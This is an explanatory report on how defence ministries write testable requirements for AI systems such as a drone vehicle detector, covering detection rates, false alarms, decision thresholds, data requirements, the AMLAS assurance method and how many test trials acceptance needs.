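# Assessing whether AI in defence systems meets its functional requirements

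## What does it mean for a defence AI system to meet its requirements?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in aerial video, plan supply runs, divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and help with personnel work. Companies supply much of this software under contract. Before a ministry accepts such a system and hands it to soldiers, someone has to establish that it does what the ministry asked for. This is harder for AI than for other software because of how AI acquires its behaviour.

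The ministry's functional requirements state what a system must do, such as detect vehicles in drone video. Its performance requirements state how well the system must do it, with a number, conditions and a measure. An invented example is finding at least 90% of vehicles, in daylight, from 100 metres up, with no more than one false alarm in ten minutes of video. A detector that found only one vehicle in fifty would still meet the functional requirement. Project teams should therefore write both requirements side by side, according to the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The MOD describes it as its principal policy framework for AI. The conditions in a performance requirement come from the operational design domain, which is the place, weather, sensors and opponents for which the ministry wants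 the system to work.

### Verification, validation and acceptance

Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, while validation shows that it meets the user's actual need. Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 90% of vehicles but sets no limit on false alarms. A detector that finds 95% of vehicles but also marks every second hay bale as a truck would pass verification. It would fail validation, because the operator would switch it off after an hour of false alarms.

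Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the MOD's research laboratory, links verification and validation to different activities. A test checks one function against a pass-or-fail criterion and usually serves verification. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement, and typically serves validation. Acceptance is a separate step in which the buyer formally decides that the delivered system fulfils the contract. A person makes this decision, informed by tests, and is accountable for it.

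The US Air Force has long organised its testing in a similar way, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks components and then whole systems against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For aircraft, operational testing follows developmental testing, and a design that fails it goes back to the developmental stage.

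The National Academies committee concluded that this clean division fails for AI. A model in service will certainly meet conditions missing from its training data. Engineers then retrain it, and the retrained model needs testing on both old and new conditions. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a related point about Britain. A system that tested well can fail six months into use, yet the UK has no separate route for buying AI, so it buys AI under assumptions designed for hardware.

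### Who needs to be confident, and of what

The user is anyone who operates, maintains or depends on the system in service. For design purposes, JSP 936 also includes people who come into contact with the system or feel its effects. Users need to know whether they can rely on a particular output in their current conditions, and what sort of mistake to expect. An average of 90% over a year of trials helps a drone operator very little if most of the misses happened in the kind of woodland now on the screen.

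The contract owner is the person or office in the buying organisation accountable for the contract and for accepting what the supplier delivers. The owner needs evidence for each requirement that would withstand a challenge from an auditor or the supplier's lawyers. The owner also needs the means to keep the system working, so the Ministry of Defence advises its teams to consider access to data and algorithms, and ownership of the tests, when they write the contract. Official guidance on keeping a system working can be thin. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced an imaginary AI programme through the planning steps of the main American route for buying software. It found weak or absent guidance on training data, when to retrain and what to do when performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme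 offices had to interpret them locally.

Suppliers know the most about the system and have the strongest interest in it passing. The Ministry of Defence requires them to show that they are competent to deliver a product to the level of confidence needed for its use, and to justify any third-party software in it. Suppliers can also fairly ask to know that the test will not fail a system that meets the requirement.

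An independent tester stands between supplier and buyer, and that independence depends largely on using separate test data, because a network can score well on data it has already seen and still perform poorly on new data. Under JSP 936, developers train the model on one set of data and use another to judge when it has trained enough, while a separate team verifies it on a third. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) similarly requires that the independent test set share no items with the developers' data and that the developers never receive it.

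All four parties talk about confidence, and the word has two meanings that need to stay apart. Statistical confidence belongs to a test. If a detector finds 90 of 100 test vehicles, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 82% to 95%. The method that produces such intervals captures the true rate about 95 times in 100, provided that the test vehicles are a fair sample of those the system will meet. A person's confidence is a state of mind: how readily an operator acts on what the detector reports. An operator who watched one splendid demonstration may have plenty of it on almost no evidence. Another, who once saw the detector label a tractor as a tank, may have none after ten thousand successful trials. (Detectors also attach a "confidence score" to each detection. That is simply one more output of the software, and it may be wrong like any other.)

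The Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it. It publishes no scale of dependability and leaves the people who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Ordinary software follows steps that programmers wrote. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A neural network detector receives a video frame as a grid of brightness and colour values. It multiplies and adds those values, layer after layer, using its weights, and outputs a set of boxes, each with a score and a label such as "tank".

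The weights are typically random at the start, so the network's boxes are nonsense. Developers then supply images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. For each batch of images, a training program computes one number, the loss, which measures how far the network's boxes are from the correct ones. The program then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would shrink the loss, and changes the weight accordingly. After many rounds, most of the boxes match, and the developers stop.

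Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. Whatever the network has learned about tanks is spread across its weights. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem. An engineer who reads the program code finds the arithmetic, which could be much the same in a program that looks for tumours.

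### The broken chain from requirement to code

Buyers of conventional software can trace a requirement down to the code. For example, a system-level requirement might be that a drone must never run out of power before it gets home. Engineers turn this into a high-level software requirement to order the drone home when its remaining charge approaches what the return flight needs. Low-level requirements specify the steps: read the battery every second, compute the energy needed to get home, add a fifth as a margin, and compare the total with the remaining charge. Each step becomes a few lines of code with a test attached. A reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the system requirement.

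The requirement that the drone report military vehicles is easy to state at a high level, as "detect vehicles in the video". But it has no low-level version, because nobody can list the patterns of pixels that make up a vehicle. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that machine learning often loses traceability in both directions at this level, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the requirements passed down to it.

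The directive offers a substitute for the missing traceability link. Engineers document and trace the parts they can still break down, such as the frame rate or the format of a report, as before. For behaviour that the system learns, they must demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the "intent" of the high-level requirement. That requirement must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. The weaker traceability also gives high-risk projects more reason to record why they chose AI over another approach.

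Dstl says that training data "partially expresses requirements". If every tank in the training images stands in an open field, the developers have in effect specified a detector of tanks in open fields, whatever they wrote in the contract. Vogelsang and Borg's interview study, as summarised in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), found that requirements for machine learning must cover training data, the data the system meets in use, and the model's behaviour. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) cites surveys in which specifying training data remains an open problem, and notes that current techniques struggle to turn a high-level requirement into a requirement on data. Training data is therefore a much weaker link between the requirements and the system than the specification it partly replaces.

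Conventional software also has bugs, and nobody tests all of it, but its faults are corrected differently. When the battery software fails a test, engineers find the faulty line and correct it. To fix a failure in the detector, they add data and retrain it, which changes weights throughout the network and can spoil detections that used to be right. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour after every update.

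Test results also generalise less well for AI than for conventional systems. Engineers who have flown an aircraft at two speeds can predict much about how it will behave at the speeds in between, and they know from physics that its behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense notes that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, at scattered points well within the conditions the system was built for. Buyers of neural networks have to rely more on testing than buyers of ordinary software, but they learn less from each test. JSP 936 acknowledges that the resulting uncertainty is too great in some applications, where the MOD must not adopt AI.

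### A drone swarm as an example

On 3 September 2026 the Ministry of Defence published a tender notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*. It sought suppliers of computer vision (software that interprets images and video) for autonomous drones operating over land within an AI-enabled swarm. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a swarm as a large group of drones working together.

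Suppliers enter their models in the AI Model Arena, a platform for trying out companies' models on defence tasks, and the MOD assesses how the models perform on a military object-detection task "rather than on written proposals alone". This makes sense because a written account of a network's design reveals little about what it will detect. Under the notice's indicative dates, Stage 1 would run from 16 September to 11 October and use a set dataset. In Stage 2, from 14 to 30 October, the suppliers who progressed would work with military users and increasingly representative data. In Stage 3, early in 2027, the selected suppliers would develop their models rapidly and show that they were suited to continued joint work. Users and realistic data are thus involved early, whereas in the old aircraft sequence they would have come at the end.

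The notice's description includes no detection rate that a model must reach. This phase may not need one, because the stated aim is a baseline for experimentation. But a competition only ranks its entrants, and the best of ten detectors may still miss too many vehicles for an infantry company to depend on it. Acceptance would require a pass mark, the measured level at which a requirement counts as met.

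The notice concerns detection. Coordination is a separate function, which the MOD is pursuing elsewhere. It involves deciding where each drone flies, which drone looks again at a doubtful object and what the others do when one is lost. Halldale's *Applied Intuition UK to Lead MOD Drone Swarm Testbed Programme* (2026) reports a Dstl contract for a test bed for trying out swarm behaviours in simulation and live flight. The consortium demonstrated its work to the MOD on 28 April, according to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes an experiment on Salisbury Plain in which Australian, American and British troops programmed swarms that autonomously picked out targets among woodland.

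### Tasks people do and tasks nobody does

Analysts have searched aerial photographs for military vehicles since the First World War, so a buyer can measure trained people's performance at detection and use this human baseline as a yardstick. A person can also usually tell whether the detector was right by looking at the image. Where AI replaces human decisions, the Ministry of Defence similarly allows a supporting case that the risk is no greater than it was when people made them.

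Coordinating a large drone swarm is a task with no human analogue. Nobody does this job now, so there is no human score to match. Twenty drones can divide twenty search areas, one each, in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 ways, or about 2.4 billion billion. The software may have to revise its choice every few seconds as batteries drain and radio links drop. An expert who studies one allocation can rarely say whether a much better one existed. Evaluators therefore need a basis other than human performance for both setting the pass mark and judging each output.

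Official test procedures are more advanced for detection than for coordination. Developers usually train a detector by supervised learning, in which every example comes with a known correct answer. A coordinator may instead be trained by reinforcement learning, in which the software makes a sequence of choices and, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, whether those choices were correct becomes clear only at the end of the task. DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing, concentrates on supervised learning as the most mature area and excludes reinforcement learning for now. But the training method does not determine whether people do a comparable task. Reinforcement learning has produced strong players of chess and go, which people also play, and a swarm coordinator might run on hand-written rules.

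The two kinds of task are the ends of a spectrum. At one end, software does the same task as a person, but faster. Dstl's ANVIL, a computer-vision system that three Army units are receiving, helps drone operators search for targets and saves them time and mental effort, according to *Developing drone technology for future warfare*. An operator could search unaided, but more slowly. In the middle, software does the same task at a greater scale. If fifty drones send back video at once, a person can check any one minute of it but cannot watch it all, and a team of analysts would introduce its own errors, such as counting one truck three times. There is therefore a human baseline for a single clip, but hardly one for all the video together. At the other end, software does a different kind of task, such as coordination.

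Where a function falls on the gradient depends on the numbers in the requirement as much as on the type of software. Three pilots with radios can coordinate three drones fairly well, so a buyer could measure their performance and compare the software with it. With a hundred drones, that human comparison is no longer available. The position of detection on the gradient can also change, depending on the sensor. The Ministry of Defence intends to extend its September competition to other sensors, and people find some sensor data much harder to read than video.

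A single requirement may combine tasks that people can check to different degrees. To "report every vehicle in the area once, within two minutes", a system must recognise vehicles, which a soldier can check. It must also merge the reports of many drones, which a team could check slowly afterwards, and send the drones to the right places in time, for which no human score exists.

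## How is a requirement written so that a neural network can be tested against it?

A neural network cannot be tested against a requirement as vague as "The system shall detect military vehicles", though it is a natural first draft. Two careful testers could watch the same drone video and disagree about whether the detector passed, because the requirement doesn't define a military vehicle or what counts as detecting one. It also doesn't specify in which conditions and how often the detector must succeed, or how many false alarms the operator will tolerate.

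Official rules mostly leave the project to decide how to test a requirement. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and European documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing but leave important decisions about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Lugo and Davis looked at American software buying and found AI-specific measures only in supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Ministry of Defence wants every requirement to include an explanation of how the project will show that it has been met, with "meaningful measures of acceptable performance", but does not supply the measures.

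### What counts as a vehicle, a hit and a fair condition

The buyer first lists the object classes, such as tanks, tracked carriers, self-propelled guns, air-defence launchers and military lorries. Borderline cases need more thought. A civilian pickup with a machine gun in the back may or may not count as a military vehicle, and the same is true of a burnt-out tank or a lorry under a net with only its bonnet showing. If the buyer does not decide these cases, the people who label the training images will each decide them in their own way, and the supplier will dispute them after the test. The requirement also needs a minimum size in the image, because a tank that covers six pixels may be too small for any detector or analyst to recognise.

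The requirement also has to define a hit. A detector draws boxes, and evaluators usually score each one by intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores 0.5, which many public benchmarks accept as a hit. That threshold is good enough for an operator who only needs to know where to look, but it may be too loose for one who needs a grid reference.

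Whether a test counts frames or vehicles can also change the result. A lorry in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 300 frames. A detector that succeeds in 95% of frames might find every lorry in nineteen frames out of twenty, or it might detect nineteen lorries in every frame and never report the twentieth. The operator would much prefer the former, so the requirement should count vehicles.

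The operational design domain must also be defined precisely, because "daylight" covers both a clear noon and a foggy dusk. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines the domain of a self-driving car's stop-sign detector by six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each feature has a few levels, which together give 1,728 combinations. A detector on a drone would need other features, such as height, camera angle, ground cover, season and camouflage.

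A list of conditions is incomplete unless it includes how often each one is expected to occur. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats the probability of each kind of input as a key part of defining the domain, because a network's overall failure rate depends on which inputs are most common. If the army expects to fly mostly over woodland, a score from a test flown mostly over farmland will be a poor guide, even if the contract lists both. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* defines testability in terms of how well testers can derive criteria from the domain and check whether they are met.

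### Detection rate, precision and false alarms

Three measures describe most of what an operator needs from a detector:

- The detection rate, which researchers call recall, is the share of real targets that the detector reports: hits ÷ (hits + misses).
- Precision is the share of reports that are real targets: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).
- False alarms per hour is the number of wrong reports that reach the operator in an hour of use.

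Suppose a drone passes over 10,000 objects in four hours. Twenty are targets and the rest are cars, tractors, sheds and hay bales. The detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly reports 1% of the other 9,980 objects as targets. The operator therefore receives 19 correct alerts and about 100 false alarms, so only about 16% of the alerts are real.

Targets are so rare that a small error rate on the other objects produces far more false alerts than real ones, even though the detector is acceptable by ordinary standards. For half the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly report only 19 of the 9,980 other objects, or about 0.2%.

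Accuracy, the share of all objects that the software handles correctly, hides the problem. This detector is right about 19 targets and about 9,880 other objects, which makes it 99% accurate. A detector that is switched off misses every vehicle the army wanted to find, yet it is 99.8% accurate because it raises no false alarms on the 9,980 non-targets. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting AI into organisations, warns in general terms that an aggregate accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors.

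Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of objects in the test. If a supplier tests the same detector on 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects, it will score 950 hits and 10 false alarms, a precision of 99%. The supplier can quote that figure in good faith, but the operator will still find that five in six alerts are false. A precision requirement must therefore specify the proportion of targets in the test. Alternatively, the buyer can limit false alarms per hour and measure them on long stretches of ordinary footage, most of which should contain no targets.

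An average over all conditions can hide poor performance in some of them. *CODEI* (2025), a paper on the design of mobile robots, models the chances of missed and false detections separately for each class of object, and lets them vary with factors such as object size, sensor resolution and weather. The US Department of Defense (2025) expects most machine-learning systems to need separate descriptions of average and worst-case performance, probably from different kinds of test. A buyer can write some of this into the requirement by adding to the overall figure a lower minimum for each class of object and type of terrain.

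### The decision threshold

The detector gives each detection a score, and the software shows the operator only those that score above a decision threshold, which the buyer can set. Lowering the threshold shows the operator more of the real targets but also more hay bales mistaken for targets. The figures below are invented and show the same network on the same four-hour flight at four thresholds.

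| Threshold | Targets found, of 20 | Detection rate | False alarms | False alarms per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 95% | 100 | 25 | 16% |
| 0.45 | 18 | 90% | 44 | 11 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 17 | 85% | 20 | 5 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 60% | 2 | 0.5 | 86% |

The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is, which depends on the mission. If a commander considers one missed vehicle as bad as ten false alarms, the errors at 0.6 are together as bad as 50 false alarms, the lowest total of any setting in the table. If a missed vehicle is as bad as a hundred false alarms, 0.3 is best. A false alarm takes up a minute or two of flight if a swarm can send a second drone to look at each alert, but an afternoon if every alert diverts an infantry platoon. The Ministry of Defence accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable,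 so the buyer should establish what happens after an alert before setting a limit on false alarms.

This network would fail a requirement for 90% detection and no more than six false alarms an hour at all four threshold settings. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better network or a better camera reduces both errors. The contract should therefore require the detector to meet both limits at the same threshold, which the supplier fixes before the test. Otherwise the supplier could truthfully report 95% detection from a test at 0.3 and half a false alarm an hour from a separate test at 0.9.

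### The finished requirement

The pass mark should be based on what the mission needs, and for detection, the performance of trained analysts can help set it. The requirement also has to allow for chance in the test results. The buyer can ask for the whole 95% confidence interval for the detection rate to lie above the pass mark, in which case finding 90 of 100 test vehicles would not meet a 90% requirement. This choice affects how many vehicles the test needs.

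Finally, the requirement must cover conditions outside the domain. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it, and to consider cases where an opponent causes this. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, sets an objective for such systems that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". The requirement must specify what toleration means in each case. A network trained on summer footage will still draw boxes on snowy scenes, possibly with high scores, so the system needs a separate way to detect the snow. It could then warn the operator, stop reporting, or continue and flag each detection. Stopping is only safe if the operator knows about it, because they could otherwise take an empty screen to mean that the field is empty. If the detector switches itself off in smoke, an opponent could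 also use smoke to disable it.

The original sentence might now become:

| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Objects | Vehicles in the five listed classes, at least 20 pixels long and at least half visible; wrecks and armed civilian pickups do not count |
| Hit | One report for each vehicle, within five seconds of its entering the picture and within 10 metres of its true position |
| Domain | Daylight, 80 to 120 metres up, farmland and woodland in equal parts, up to moderate rain, with and without camouflage nets |
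| Pass marks | At one fixed threshold: at least 90% of vehicles overall, at least 80% for each class in each terrain, and no more than six false alarms an hour |
| Confidence | The 95% interval for each figure lies wholly on the right side of its pass mark |
| Outside the domain | In fog, snow or darkness, a warning to the operator within ten seconds, in at least 95% of trials |
| Version | The named network, threshold, camera and onboard computer |

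*AI-GRACE* lists similar contents for an assurance requirement: the claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. The version is easy to forget, but a result applies only to one set of weights at one threshold on one camera, and a supplier who changes any of these has a different detector. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook for practitioners likewise calls for documents on whole systems as well as on models.

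### Data as part of the specification

The network learns what a self-propelled gun looks like from the training images, not from this table, so the buyer needs requirements for the data as well. The Ministry of Defence looks for data that is relevant to the intended behaviour in the domain, complete in covering the range of possible inputs, balanced for the network, and accurate in reflecting the real application.

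Footage of British lorries on Salisbury Plain in July has limited relevance to detecting foreign lorries in a Baltic winter. The ministry's definition of accuracy covers the sensor as well as the labels, so images from a better camera than the drone will carry are inaccurate even if they are carefully labelled.

Completeness and balance conflict. Complete data reflect how often things occur in the real world. If one military vehicle in 500 is an air-defence launcher, a realistic set of 5,000 vehicles contains ten launchers. During training, a network could fail on all ten with hardly any effect on its total loss. Developers therefore add launchers until the network learns them, and the ministry's guidance allows for this over-representation of rare classes. But launchers are then more common in the data than in the field, and a tester who measured precision on a similar set would get the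 inflated 99% from the earlier example.

Paterson and colleagues advise verifiers to gather challenging cases by trying to make the network fail, and accept that the verification set will contain more hard cases than real life does. The Ministry of Defence wants verification data to include edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the domain. A detection rate from such a set shows how well the network handles hard cases, and will probably be lower than the rate in service. Buyers need a second, representative set to estimate the rate in service, and should be wary of any single percentage that combines results from both sets.

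The ministry's rule that training, test and verification data be separate is also harder to follow than it sounds. Developers often split one collection at random. If the collection is video, the network may then be verified on frames almost identical to neighbouring frames it was trained on. The ministry asks projects to check that the parts of a split collection have the same characteristics as the whole, but this does not solve the problem. It also asks them to collect verification data separately where possible, which avoids it. For the drone detector, separate collection means different flights, over different ground, on different days.

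Projects that lack images can generate synthetic ones, but the ministry warns that a network may respond to different features from those a person notices. For example, if the synthetic tanks all had slightly sharper edges than their surroundings, the network would learn to find sharp edges, even though the tanks looked convincing to a person.

### AMLAS: from system to model to data

Engineers at the University of York have turned this reasoning into a procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), first published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages cover assurance scope, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers write an argument that connects their claims to evidence, and together these arguments form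 a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the stop-sign detector. They first ask how many stop signs the whole car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing that figure by the number of signs on such a journey gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then use the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance to derive three requirements for the detector, stated without reference to machine learning. It must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

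The next stage translates the requirements into terms that suit a neural network. The example uses mean average precision, a common score in object detection. For each class of object, evaluators vary the threshold across its range and average the precision over the resulting detection rates. They then take the mean over all classes. The detector must score at least 0.90, and must still do so across the ranges of rain, fog, glare and the other features in the table.

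From there the engineers derive five requirements on the data. The images must represent those from the car's own camera. They must show only signs found on British roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. Every sign in the Highway Code must appear equally often. Every workable combination of conditions must appear. When the engineers check their data, they find that the images come from Germany and include irrelevant signs, which they have to remove. Heavy rain is scarce, so they add synthetic images. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife are also scarce, so they merge these into one class. The merger satisfies the requirement for balance partly by changing which signs the detector can tell apart. The owner of a military system would want to know if tanks and self-propelled guns had been merged in the same way.

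Translating the requirements into a single score is the weakest step. Paterson and colleagues write that one value can rarely define safe performance, and they ask engineers to justify 0.90 by showing that a network with that score meets all three original requirements. That would be hard to show, because a score averaged over thresholds fixes neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate at the threshold the car will use. A buyer can avoid this problem by letting developers train towards any score they like and running the acceptance test on the original requirements. The original requirements need scrutiny too. At 30 frames a second, a 1% chance of a false detection in each frame allows about 1,000 false detections an hour, unless later software filters them out.

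Pai shows how such filtering enters the calculation, using a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs at airports. An earlier safety assessment allowed the system to miss signs with a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign. The network gets twelve images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network's misses in different images are independent. If three detections are enough, the network can miss the sign in nearly 30% of images and still meet the target. If the software requires six, which gives better protection against false alerts, the network can miss the sign in only about 12% of images.

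Real misses are seldom independent, since a bush that hides a sign in one image probably hides it in the next. Pai also points out that a network that has stopped learning will repeat the same error whenever it receives the same input. This is another reason to run the drone detector's acceptance test on whole passes over a vehicle, even if the developers also measure individual frames.

AMLAS includes a check that buyers could use before anyone trains a network. Engineers can simulate the complete system with a detector that exactly meets the proposed requirement. For the swarm, they would take a simulated mission with known vehicle positions, delete 10% of the correct reports at random, add six false alarms an hour and give the resulting feed to the soldiers who would use it. If the soldiers cannot do their job with it, the requirement is too weak. The engineers should repeat the exercise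 with the deletions concentrated in one wood, because real detectors tend to fail in clusters.

AMLAS covers safety requirements, mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. Finding a tank is usually a matter of effectiveness rather than safety, but the same chain of requirements works if it starts from what the infantry company needs to know and when.

### Requirements that a poor system can meet

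A requirement can be precise and measurable but still useless. For example, a detector with ten classes of vehicle might have an average precision of 0.98 on nine of them and 0.20 on air-defence launchers. Its mean average precision would be 0.902, so it would pass a requirement of 0.90 while missing most of the launchers, which could shoot down friendly helicopters.

*EPSM* (2025), on self-driving cars, criticises the usual detection scores for neglecting an object's type and speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) tries to fix this by combining the quality of a detection, the object's relevance to a possible collision and the time the detection took. A military version might weight launchers above lorries, and early reports above late ones. But the metric was designed as a single value for easy comparison, so strength in one respect can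 still hide weakness in another. For acceptance, separate minimum scores for the classes that matter most are cruder but safer. The US Department of Defense recommends mapping each model measure to a measure of mission performance. This would quickly expose the problem of a mean over ten classes hiding poor detection of launchers, because someone would have to explain how that mean relates to the safety of a helicopter crew.

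Another bad habit is to copy the pass mark from a public benchmark because the best published score looks ambitious but achievable. A score of 0.90 on a well-known collection of photographs depends on the benchmark's definition of a hit and on the photographs themselves, where the objects may be large, well lit and present in nearly every picture. The same score may be unachievable from a drone, with vehicles 20 pixels long under trees, and the buyer will then reject a detector that soldiers would have found useful. In open desert, 0.90 may be far too lenient. The network's training data may also include some of the public images, in which case part of the score reflects memorisation.

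The last fault is a domain that the buyer has drawn so narrowly that passing means little. It can be limited, for example, to dry weather, open ground, midday and no camouflage. A detector might score 99% within such a domain and be useless on most days. This fault is the hardest to spot because the test report will be truthful. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states that evidence supports a claim about a system in service only as far as the test article, conditions, sampled points and measures correspond to operational reality.

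A narrow domain is sometimes sensible, as when an army wants a detector for desert use now and is willing to wait for one that works in forests. The buyer can check whether a domain is too narrow by working out how much of the planned flying falls inside it. If half the flying hours are in good light, 60% of those are dry and 40% of the dry ones are over open ground, the domain covers 12% of the flying. The ministry could then accept a detector that meets the requirement but has evidence behind it for only that 12%.

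## How much testing shows that the requirement is met?

A buyer who wants at least 90% of vehicles found could fly the drone past 22 vehicles and accept the detector only if it finds them all. The number comes from a short calculation. If the detector finds each vehicle with probability R, and one result has no bearing on the next, it finds n vehicles in a row with probability Rⁿ. The buyer wants a detector that falls short of R to have little chance of such a run. For a confidence level C, that chance must be at most 1 − C:

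Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With R = 0.90 and C = 0.90, this is −2.303 / −0.105 = 21.9, which rounds up to 22. The same formula gives the other entries below, all for tests that allow no misses.

| Required success rate | Trials for 90% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

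If the permitted failure rate is cut to a tenth, testers need about ten times as many trials to show that a system meets it. When the permitted rate is very low, they need more trials than any army could run.

### Buyer's risk and supplier's risk

The 22-vehicle test protects the buyer fairly well. A detector with a true rate just under 90% has a 9.8% chance of passing, and this is the buyer's risk. But a detector with a true rate of 95%, which misses half as many vehicles as the contract permits, passes only 32% of the time (0.95²² = 0.32), so the supplier's risk is 68%. In the other rows of the table, a system with half the permitted failure rate also passes about 32% of the time, because halving the failure rate roughly takes the square root of the chance of passing, and the square root of 0.10 is about 0.32. To have a 90% chance of passing the 22-vehicle test, a supplier would need a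 detector that finds 99.5% of vehicles.

"90% confidence" is also easy to misread as a 90% chance that a detector that passed meets the requirement. Suppose 100 detectors take the test, of which 90 are just under the requirement and ten have a true rate of 95%. On average, about nine of the 90 and three of the ten would pass, so three quarters of the detectors that passed would fall short of the requirement.

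If the ministry accepts a detector that doesn't meet the requirement (the buyer's error), soldiers aren't warned about the vehicles it misses. The ministry also has to pay for the repair, after acceptance has used up much of its leverage. If the ministry rejects a detector that does meet the requirement, the supplier faces a retest, a late payment or a lost contract. This hurts the ministry as well, since the army goes without a useful detector and sensible suppliers raise their prices to cover an unfair test.

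Both risks fall if the test is longer and allows some misses. For n vehicles and at most c misses, the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c misses. The probability of exactly k misses is C(n, k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the true detection rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles out of n. A short program can try each pair of n and c until both risks are at most 10%. The smallest plan that works for true rates of 90% and 95% is 187 vehicles with at most 13 misses. (Allowing 12 misses nearly works. The buyer then needs 175 vehicles, at which point the supplier's risk is 10.1%.)

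| Test | Chance that a detector just under 90% passes | Chance that a 95% detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| 22 vehicles, no misses | 9.8% | 68% |
| 52 vehicles, at most 2 misses | 9.7% | 49% |
| 187 vehicles, at most 13 misses | 9.8% | 8.7% |

To pass the longest test, a detector has to find 174 of the 187 vehicles, or 93%. A supplier who scores 91% against a 90% requirement will object to failing, so the contract should state the number of permitted misses from the start.

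The size of the test depends mostly on the gap between the detection rate the buyer cannot accept and the rate the supplier expects to achieve. If the detector's true detection rate is 98%, the 52-vehicle test keeps both risks below 10%. If the true rate is 92%, the test needs more than 1,300 vehicles. A detector with little margin over the pass mark is therefore expensive to test, and the supplier may do better to spend the money on improving it.

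The invented requirement in the previous section, that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 90%, is stricter. A detector whose true detection rate is exactly 90% would pass only about one time in 40, and the test needs about 300 vehicles to keep the supplier's risk at 10% when the true rate is 95%. False alarms need a separate calculation based on hours of footage. Distinguishing a detector with six false alarms an hour from one with four takes about eight hours of video at 10% risk on each side, if the alarms occur independently.

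### When 12,000 frames are worth 44 trials

All these figures assume independent trials, but neighbouring frames of video are far from independent. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If 40 lorries are each in view for 300 frames, and results for the same lorry have a correlation of 0.9, the 12,000 frames carry about as much information as 44 independent trials.

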